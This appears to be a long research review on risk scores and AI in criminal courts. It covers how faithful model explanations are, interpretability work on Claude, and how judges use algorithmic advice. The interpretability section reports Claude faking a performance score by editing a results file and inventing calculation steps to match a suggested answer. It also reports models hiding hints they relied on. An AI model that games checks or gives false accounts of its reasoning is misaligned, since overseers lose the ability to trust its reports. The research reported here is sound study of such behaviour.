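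Language models can also make decisions without any training on local records. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) tested Llama 3, an open model long since surpassed by newer ones, using the facts behind a standard risk score for people arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin. It recommended cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. *Judge AI* (2026) tested whether a language model applies the law correctly. The model followed precedent more accurately than human judges had under almost identical conditions in an earlier experiment. Its decisions closely resembled those of students who had taken part, so it is unclear whether strict adherence to precedent made it a better judge. Neither experiment compared the language model with an interpretable one.

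### Why tables differ from faces

Having only a few facts from each person's criminal record limits how well any model can predict reoffending. Suppose 100 people have identical entries for age, charges and prior arrests, and 45 of them reoffend. Any model must make the same prediction for all of them, so it can be right about at most 55. The data omit whatever separates the 45 from the others, perhaps a lost job or a new friend. Most of the recorded facts also have a simple relationship to risk, which tends to rise with prior arrests and fall with age. Once a model captures those trends, a more complex one can improve on it only slightly and may fit noise in the data.

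The New York study is a partial exception. Its dataset had only about fifty variables, but with 443,751 records to learn from, the boosted trees found combinations of facts that the regression missed. The number of records therefore matters as well as the number of variables, although Kentucky's 250,000 records produced only small gaps between models.

Photographs differ from criminal records because you can't tell whose face it is from one pixel's brightness, and moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel. A points score based on single pixels would be useless, so a network has to combine thousands of them into edges, shapes and proportions that stay stable when the light or angle changes. A clear photograph also contains most of what is needed to identify the person, whereas a criminal record contains only a little of what determines someone's future. Sound recordings and free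 text resemble photographs in that their meaning depends on how the parts combine. When Rosen and Culotta removed the clerks' notes from their model, its score fell from 57 to 53 per cent, the largest drop from removing any single kind of information.

Medical researchers report the same contrast. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* says that machine learning excels with images, text and signals, but has less advantage on tables of clinical data, which tend to be small and noisy, with few predictors.

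Requiring interpretability probably does reduce accuracy in face matching. Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs as well would rule out most opaque risk scores, but it would still allow face-matching networks unless someone built an interpretable model that performed as well. The realistic alternatives to these networks for police are a human examiner or no search at all.

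A network can be the best available tool and still be too unreliable for a particular use. If a program wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people, a search through a million photographs would produce about ten false matches, and a blurred image from a security camera could produce many more. A court would need error rates for searches of that size with pictures of that quality.

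### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test of risk scores would compare the best opaque and interpretable methods on the same records, drawn from the jurisdiction that plans to use the scores. It should include neural networks and boosted trees among the opaque methods, and additive models and short point scores among the interpretable ones, with equal effort spent on tuning each. If the opaque model also uses free text, the interpretable one should get facts that people have extracted from that text. Otherwise the test could not separate the benefit of extra information from the benefit of complexity.

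The testers should then score both on later cases neither side has seen, using arrests and convictions as separate outcomes. They would have to deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. Besides AUC, they should report calibration and the number of wrong detentions and wrong releases at the cut-off the court would use, separately for each group of defendants.

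The test would also need to be large. If two models make different predictions for one person in ten, it takes about 7,800 test cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy. The whole Broward County dataset has fewer cases than that.

Equally accurate models could still give the same person different risk estimates, as rule lists can. For such cases in the Catalan prison data, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* proposes a "lowest-risk policy". If two equally accurate models estimate a prisoner's risk at 30 and 60 per cent, the policy would use 30, because neither model has a better record to justify the higher figure.

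## Do explanations of neural networks report how the network decided?

When a neural network predicts better than a readable model, as in face matching, a court that uses the network has to rely on separate methods to explain its decisions. A false explanation can sound as sensible as a true one, so researchers have to experiment on the network to find out whether an explanation is faithful.

### Testing an explanation by changing the facts

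The basic test of an explanation is to change a fact it cites and run the network again, much as one can test an official's stated reasons. Testers can also change the facts that the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference to the output.

The result can depend on which output the tester checks. When a 22-year-old has six arrests, youth fails the test as a reason for the toy network's "high risk" label, but it still helps to explain the score, which would be much lower if the person were 25.

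Removing a fact also means putting something in its place. That is easy for an arrest count, but blanking out part of a photograph produces a picture unlike any in the training data, so the output may change only because the picture is odd. A method called Remove and Retrain avoids this by deleting the supposedly important features from the data and retraining the network. If accuracy barely falls, the features were not very important. But the retrained network is not the one that made the decision, and a defence expert examining a vendor's product usually can't retrain it.

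### When methods disagree about the same defendant

Two methods can also give different explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on the records of 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had labelled each one high or low risk. The network used seven facts, including age, sex, race and number of prior crimes. They then explained its outputs with LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each input changes.

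In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods, the two methods tended to rank the seven facts in opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for a logistic regression. It was even stronger for a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For the 22-year-old with two arrests, they give these values for the toy network's score *z*:

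| Method | Age | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, compared with 25 or over and no arrests | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, compared with 25 or over and no arrests | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| SHAP, compared with under 25 and no arrests | 0 | 2 |

The gradient is the slope of the score at the defendant's record, calculated as if age could change gradually. The second method multiplies each slope by the value of the fact. Integrated Gradients averages each fact's slope along a straight path from the comparison person to the defendant, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two people on that fact. None of these calculations contains a mistake, but the most important fact could be age, arrests or neither, depending on the method.

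Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. One had seen a loan refusal that a bankruptcy made more likely according to one method and less likely according to another. In a separate online study, the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. In 86 per cent of responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. In court, an expert for either side could pick the method that suited that side's case.

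*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more often. That would leave experts less room to choose a convenient explanation. It would not establish that the explanation was faithful, because methods can agree and still be wrong about how the network decided.

### A limit on attribution methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing at questions a defendant might ask. A complete method has local accuracy, meaning that the shares add up to the full difference from the comparison score. A method is linear if, when a model only adds up a separate curve for each fact, a fact's share depends only on its own curve.

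Suppose two networks score people by age alone. Both give a score of 0.7 to a 22-year-old defendant and 0.2 to a 40-year-old used for comparison. Completeness requires the method to give age a share of 0.5, the difference between the two scores, in both networks. In the first network the score falls steadily with age, while in the second it rises until 25 and then falls. Being a year older would therefore lower the defendant's score in the first network and raise it in the second, but the explanations are identical.

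Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen for any two ways a network might behave near the defendant's record. For each, there is a network that behaves that way, and both networks give the fact the same share. Whatever rule someone uses to interpret the shares, it follows that:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a behaviour when the network has it, and its specificity is its chance of ruling the behaviour out when the network does not. Each is calculated for the network on which the rule does worst by that measure. Deciding by coin toss gives a sensitivity and a specificity of ½ each, which add up to 1.

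The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the fact can vary well beyond the small change in question, and that the comparison group includes people outside that range. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to bend almost anywhere, as neural networks are. The theorem does not apply to plain weighted sums, which these methods usually describe correctly.

To test whether networks trained on real data are easier to explain than the ones in the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. LIME and plain gradients could do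 better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model many times to answer it. For example, a lawyer who wants to know whether being a year older would lower a defendant's score should change the age and rerun the model. This advice supports using counterfactual explanations, as long as someone has checked them by running the model. A defendant without access to the model cannot run these checks and has to rely on weaker evidence.

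Researchers have also shown that post hoc methods can produce innocuous explanations of a biased recidivism model's outputs. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude that such methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly.

### Finding the steps inside a network

Rerunning a model with altered inputs shows which facts affect the score but not how the network uses them. If changing a defendant's postcode changes the score, the network might be using the postcode as a sign of distance from the courthouse or as a stand-in for race, and a lawyer would want to know which. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by identifying the steps the network takes between input and score.

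In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model made by their employer, Anthropic. To get around superposition, they trained a substitute for the model's hidden units, made up of 30 million "features", few of which are active at any time. They labelled a feature by reading passages of text that activate it. For example, "Texas" is a reasonable label for a feature that responds to mentions of Austin, Houston and the Alamo.

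For a given prompt, the researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next word. They removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings. The result is a proposed circuit, a set of features and connections that together carry out a computation. Because this circuit comes from the substitute, they tested it by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

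In one example, Claude completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The proposed circuit contained "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell, but features for naming a capital barely changed. They then replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" activity from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step. The circuit also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route was not the only one.

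A medical example is closer to professional judgment. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked which further symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt did not name. When they suppressed those features, Claude's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of another condition that could explain her case.

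### How much of a network researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the circuits they describe cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and they warn that the method could easily miss an important computation. An expert who found no sign of race in a circuit would therefore have weak evidence that the network had ignored race. If the expert did find race there, and suppressing it changed the output, that would be much stronger evidence that the network had used it.

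Part of the gap comes from attention, the mechanism that moves information between words in a language model. The method takes as given which words the model attends to and does not explain why. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) adds that a single link in such a circuit can depend on dozens of attention components.

Long outputs are also hard to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, notes that most methods for finding circuits explain a single token, which is a word or part of one. A 1,000-word opinion would need more than a thousand circuits, and researchers still find it hard to combine them into one explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can usually understand the overall picture of one circuit within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language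 models to label the features, which would save some of that time.

Newer methods translate a model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an internal state in a short text and another to rebuild the state from that text alone. The rebuilt states captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in their original language.

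The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king who does not appear in the text. In a criminal case, the invented detail might be an arrest. To deal with this, the researchers look for themes that recur over several words. When they edited a description to change the rhyme Claude was planning in a poem, the change worked only about half the time.

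Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes patterns inside Claude that correspond to words it could write but has not written. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active before it answered eight. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered six. In another test, Claude faked a performance score by editing the results file, and the pattern for "manipulation" became active as it wrote the false figures.

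These patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. With them blocked, Claude could do almost no multi-step reasoning, but it classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A "high risk" label is a classification, so a language model might produce one mostly through activity that this technique can't read.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever fully understand a large network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that the field has so far dissected only toy models and small fragments of larger ones, and warns that people can mistake their own stories for the network's computation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where it can measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025),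 the team's leader, Neel Nanda, cited a case in which a simple technique had worked better than complex ones. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict how the most important scientific breakthroughs will prove useful.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) offers a more hopeful view, that a mathematical theory of how networks learn should help researchers find the networks' mechanisms. But it notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Without one, researchers may disagree about whether they have found a network's mechanisms.

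Nanda suggested in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be useful alongside other safety techniques. That may be enough for a company looking for dangerous behaviour across millions of conversations, but it is less helpful to one defendant. If a decision depends on ten concepts and a method has an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting each, the method will find all ten only about 35 per cent of the time.

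### Reasons that language models write

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can differ from the computation that produces the answer, even when it looks like the explanation a court wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59 and then how it had got 95. Claude described the school method of adding six and nine, carrying the one and adding the tens. But in the circuit the researchers traced, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, six and nine, to work out that the sum ended in five.

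A second example is more worrying for courts. Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, a calculation it can't do directly. The prompt included a claim that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got four. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the traced circuit showed that it had got this number by dividing the suggested answer by five. When the researchers changed the suggestion, Claude's written steps changed to fit. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Claude calculated the answer properly and ignored wrong suggestions.

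Larger studies use the same idea without tracing circuits. Testers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason mentioned the hint in less than 20 per cent of the cases where they had relied on it. In a criminal case, the hint might be the prosecutor's proposed sentence or a name that suggests the defendant's race.

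Another test deletes one step of the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 leading models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary to the answer. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks and 24 per cent on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

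A step can be unnecessary without being false. A judge who gives two independent grounds for a ruling could drop either and reach the same result. The low figures are therefore weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than the failure to mention hints that changed the answer.

How faithful a model's written reasoning is seems to depend on both its training and the type of problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained to reason are more faithful than others. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model may need to write out a long calculation of time served, but it may be able to judge whether someone should get bail without writing any steps. In that case, the reasons it gives could have little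 to do with its answer.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) combines the two lines of research by comparing a model's written reasoning with traced circuits. The method could help find false reasons automatically, but it depends on an approximate copy of the model, as the work on Claude did.

### Language models as judges

Legal experiments can show what influences a model's rulings even when its opinions do not. Researchers can change something legally irrelevant, such as how sympathetic a party is, while keeping the law the same, and they know in advance which result the law requires. Published cases allow neither, and models may have seen the published opinions in training. In *Judge AI*, a language model and human judges worked from the same kind of materials, in a case that the researchers could vary, and the model followed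 precedent more closely than the judges did. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated such experiments on several models.

The experiments in *Silicon Formalism* involved a dispute over which place's law should apply. The court's location shifted GPT-4.1's rulings in the opposite direction from those of human judges and other models. One possible explanation in the paper is that GPT-4.1 favoured the law of the place where both parties lived, regardless of legal doctrine. Someone reading a single ruling would be unlikely to notice this preference, because a well-written opinion could cite respectable authority for either choice.

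*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had twenty models or versions of models act as judges and hear arguments from other models of differing ability. If the more capable advocate wins whichever side it argues, its skill has influenced the result, and an opinion that discusses only the law omits that influence, whether a model or a human judge wrote it.

A fluent opinion can provide the legal justification that account-giving requires, but a stated reason gives grounds for contesting the decision only if refuting it could change the result. Suppose a language model recommends detention, citing two missed court dates, and the defence proves that the defendant was in hospital on both. If the model then recommends detention again but cites unstable housing instead, the first reason gave the defence no useful grounds for contesting the decision.

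A human judge could also replace a refuted reason with another, and no one can rerun a hearing to find out whether the judge would. Testers can correct a case file, run a language model on it hundreds of times and count how often the recommendation changes, so they could test the model's stated reasons more strictly than a judge's. Until they do, a model's fluent opinion is only an argument for the result, and a person would have to check and adopt it before anyone could be held accountable for it.

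### What would show that a decision had been explained

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for written reasoning. The reasoning must determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. Testers could adapt these conditions to any explanation of a network's decision about a defendant.

Suppose a network with 40 inputs labels the 22-year-old "high risk", and an expert says the reason is that the defendant is under 25 and has at least two prior arrests. The expert should write down the expected result of each test in advance. The label should stay the same when testers keep those two facts fixed and vary the other 38 inputs across realistic records. It should disappear if they raise the age to 25 or remove an arrest.

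If none of 300 randomly chosen records changes the label, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred such records would. This is weaker than a proof, but checking a proposed explanation this way takes only a few hundred runs, so it is practical even for a large network, where finding the shortest explanation may be infeasible. An independent expert should choose the records, since a vendor could pick ones it knows will pass.

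An explanation that cites an internal step needs another test. If the expert says the network used a postcode as a stand-in for race, researchers should locate that step, suppress it in the original network and check whether the score changes as predicted. For a language model, testers should repeat every run because its answers can vary. They should also test whether adding or removing possible influences that the opinion does not mention, such as the prosecutor's proposed sentence, changes the answer.

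An explanation of a face match would need to use terms that people can check, such as the shape of the jaw. Testers would alter the jaw in the photograph, and nothing else, to see whether the suspect ranked lower on the list of candidates. They would then change the lighting, the hair and the background, which should have little effect on the suspect's rank. If the suspect dropped just as far when only the background changed, the jaw would not explain the match.

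## Do people control the systems that advise them?

Even an explanation that passes all of these tests makes no difference if the official ignores it. The advisory view depends on officials following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Some may instead accept bad advice, which is called automation bias, and others may reject good advice. Officials may also overrule the same score more often for defendants of one race than for those of another.

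A judge who agrees with 90 per cent of a tool's recommendations may be copying them, or may have reached the same conclusions alone. The rate at which officials agree with a tool can't be used to tell which is happening. To find out, researchers have to estimate what the officials would have decided without the advice.

### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran the first randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions in real cases. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on age and criminal history. In the trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered each case as it arrived. If the last digit was even, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation for either cash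 bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. If the digit was odd, the staff calculated the scores but kept them from the judge.

In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from the lawyers. The A2J Lab, the Harvard Law School research group that ran the trial, says the decision "rests always with the judicial officer". Cases entered the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The results so far cover 1,891 people, about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled.

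*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* compares the recommendations with the judge's decisions:

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

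The judge's decisions matched about 70 per cent of the recommendations when the judge had not seen them, so most of the agreement was not caused by the advice. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

Showing the judge the scores had almost no effect on how many people got cash bail. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 people without seeing their scores and to 705 after seeing them. Imai and colleagues report that 211 people in the first group were linked to new crimes and 218 missed court, compared with 202 and 221 in the second.

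These counts also help get around the problem of missing outcomes. Nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but because assignment was random, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge gave signature bonds to 494 such people without the scores and 503 with them. At face value, the scores spared a handful of people unnecessary cash bail, however many such people there were in total. A difference that small could easily be chance, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy.

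Seeing recommendations also did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing which ones to reject. The researchers then looked for a rule about when to show them. The best rule they found would show a recommendation only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, and would prevent about one error in every hundred cases.

The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. About 30 per cent of the people released without the scores were linked to new crimes, and with 705 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about five percentage points. The scores could have cut that rate to 26 per cent without the trial detecting it. The judge might also have learned from the even-numbered cases which facts the tool penalised and applied this to the odd-numbered ones, which would make the scores look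 less influential than they were. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County records to simulate how the design of such an experiment can change the effect it measures.

### Following a recommendation

A recommendation can influence judges even when it adds no new information about risk. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the scoring system in use from March 2011 rated 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011 a new policy recommended that judges not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, but it did not change how the score was calculated.

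*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of a recommendation. It compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, before and after June 2011. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50 per cent for the low- and moderate-risk group.

Part of that rise may have occurred because the policy also required judges to consider risk levels, which some had been ignoring. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. From judges' decisions there, she inferred that they had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for people just below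 the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, whom any judge would already have known to be low risk.

Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. This differs from ordinary automation bias, because the judge can follow the recommendation without trusting the tool's forecast any more than before. It is also a problem for the advisory view, which puts a person in charge so that somebody will answer for the decision.

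Elections appear to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

Neither study shows that judges routinely accept bad advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions in March 2026. They found no evidence of over-reliance and concluded that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They did not pool the results, but they report a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release*. It combined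 22 observational studies and found that adopting a tool was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and recidivism (odds ratio 0.85).

An odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce an incarceration rate of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent, and one of 0.85 would reduce a recidivism rate of 30 per cent to about 27 per cent. Those would be worthwhile gains, but Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak. A court that adopts a risk tool may also hire more pretrial staff or change its bail rules, and anyone who simply compared results before and after would credit the tool with the effects of those changes too.

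### Overriding good advice, or never reading it

In Virginia, judges sentencing people for nonviolent felonies used a risk score meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. The judge saw a ticked box on the cover sheet, "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", and had to look through the worksheets behind it to find the score.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the risk assessment tool but often departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. As a result, the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. The 2019 version reported that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

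Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but young defendants would have received longer sentences, because youth raised the risk score while judges tended to treat it as a reason for leniency. A judge who spares a 19-year-old prison may therefore have a good reason to set aside an accurate forecast, so researchers cannot count every departure from a score at sentencing as a mistake.

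Mistakes are easier to identify in bail decisions because the law largely limits judges to considering the risk of misconduct. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 per cent of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. This failure is the most damaging one for the advisory view, because randomly overriding a tool that is usually right reduces accuracy.

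The remaining judges did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later version of the study that used extra details from case files to find out why. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although addresses did not predict misconduct particularly well. With only 62 judges, these differences are suggestive at most. They fit the argument that a person can add information the tool lacks, but also suggest that it is easy to add noise.

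Other officials barely use the advice. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Years of public criticism had already led the state to weaken the tool. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the final version did not show judges a risk score. It encouraged them to order more information about low- and high-risk defendants, but none of the judges wanted to change how they ordered reports.

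Defence lawyers can be just as reluctant to use these systems. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would get. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. Yet they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

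In interviews, some lawyers distrusted a program that lacked information they had about the case. Others doubted that it was worth changing their routine, and ethical questions about its design also deterred some people. A lawyer who knows that a key witness has withdrawn, for instance, can reasonably distrust a prediction made without that information. But missing information is a poor reason to ignore the software altogether if its predictions are still better on average.

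Low use also makes other findings hard to interpret. UMass Chan Medical School suggests that some studies found no effect on racial disparities because judges did not receive the scores or did not use them. In those cases, the lack of an effect is weak evidence of what would happen if judges relied on the scores. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, estimate that greater compliance with the recommendations would not affect public safety.

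### Overriding unequally by race

Judges can also use a tool differently for different groups, and their average rate of agreement with it will hide this. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 black and 100 white defendants, and a judge overrides it for 30 of the black defendants and 10 of the white ones. The judge agrees with the tool in 80 per cent of these cases, but is three times as likely to override a recommendation of release when the defendant is black.

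Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, reports that Stevenson and Doleac found that black defendants in Virginia received sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than white defendants with the same risk score. To test whether the gap arose because black defendants were riskier than their scores implied, the researchers built an alternative score that included race, but the gap hardly changed.

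The score itself was a separate source of inequality. Among people with the same guideline sentence, black defendants were ten percentage points less likely than white defendants to be classed as low risk. An audit would have to examine both scores and sentences to distinguish this inequality from the effect of how judges used the score. It is less clear whether the tool widened the racial gap in sentences, because the estimated change was small and could have been due to chance.

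Virginia's rules did little to expose the pattern. Judges had to give written reasons for sentencing outside the guideline range, but the state had widened that range to include the recommended alternatives to prison. Judges therefore complied whether they followed or ignored the recommendation, and didn't have to explain either choice. Lumbroso proposes that officials record what would have changed each decision. However, a judge can always write a respectable reason afterwards, and Lumbroso accepts that the Virginia study does not show that requiring reasons would have reduced the gap.

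The evidence from elsewhere is less worrying, but limited. Imai and colleagues found that the scores had no substantial effect on racial differences in Dane County, though there were tentative signs that they made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently, but few of the studies were of high quality.

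### Whether explanations help people catch errors

If officials knew why a tool had produced a score, they might be better at deciding when to override it. Experimenters have tested this mostly on volunteers, and they need to measure more than overall accuracy. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 700 are right, and an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept any of them:

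| Outcome | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 700 | 560 | 630 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 300 | 120 | 90 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 1,000 | 680 | 720 |

The explanation improves accuracy only because people follow the tool more often, and the tool is usually right. They also catch fewer of its errors than before, so a defendant with a wrong score would be worse off.

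Two experiments from 2021 used recidivism predictions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and colleagues had some volunteers decide alone, gave others a model's prediction, and gave a third group the prediction with an explanation. Seeing a prediction tended to improve accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanation improved it further. People could tell to some extent when the model was wrong, but the explanation did not significantly improve that ability.

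In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin compared several kinds of explanation on two tasks: predicting recidivism and identifying types of forest, a subject few people know much about. On the forest task, many of the explanations had none of the benefits they were looking for. On recidivism, showing how much each factor contributed to the prediction was more useful. Counterfactual explanations did not seem to help people trust the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A counterfactual can still help a defendant who knows that an arrest on their record is somebody else's, but a judge who doesn't know this has no reason to question the score.

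Explanations can also lead people to rely too much on AI in other tasks. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In follow-up work, lists of important factors had this effect, but showing people similar examples improved their decisions. In a 2025 study of language models by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling the two apart when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

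This suggests that a judge would benefit more from information they can check than from a longer explanation of the model. If a score depends on two prior arrests, the screen could link to both arrest records, with names and dates of birth. The judge might then notice that one record belongs to someone else, which an explanation of how the model weighs arrests would not reveal.

### Green's case against oversight rules

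Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments rely on human oversight as a safeguard, but that it does not work. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, some restrict decisions made solely by machine, others stress that officials may depart from a recommendation, and others require the human role to be meaningful, for example by having officials understand the system. All of them assume that people can supervise an algorithm effectively, but Green thinks the evidence shows otherwise.

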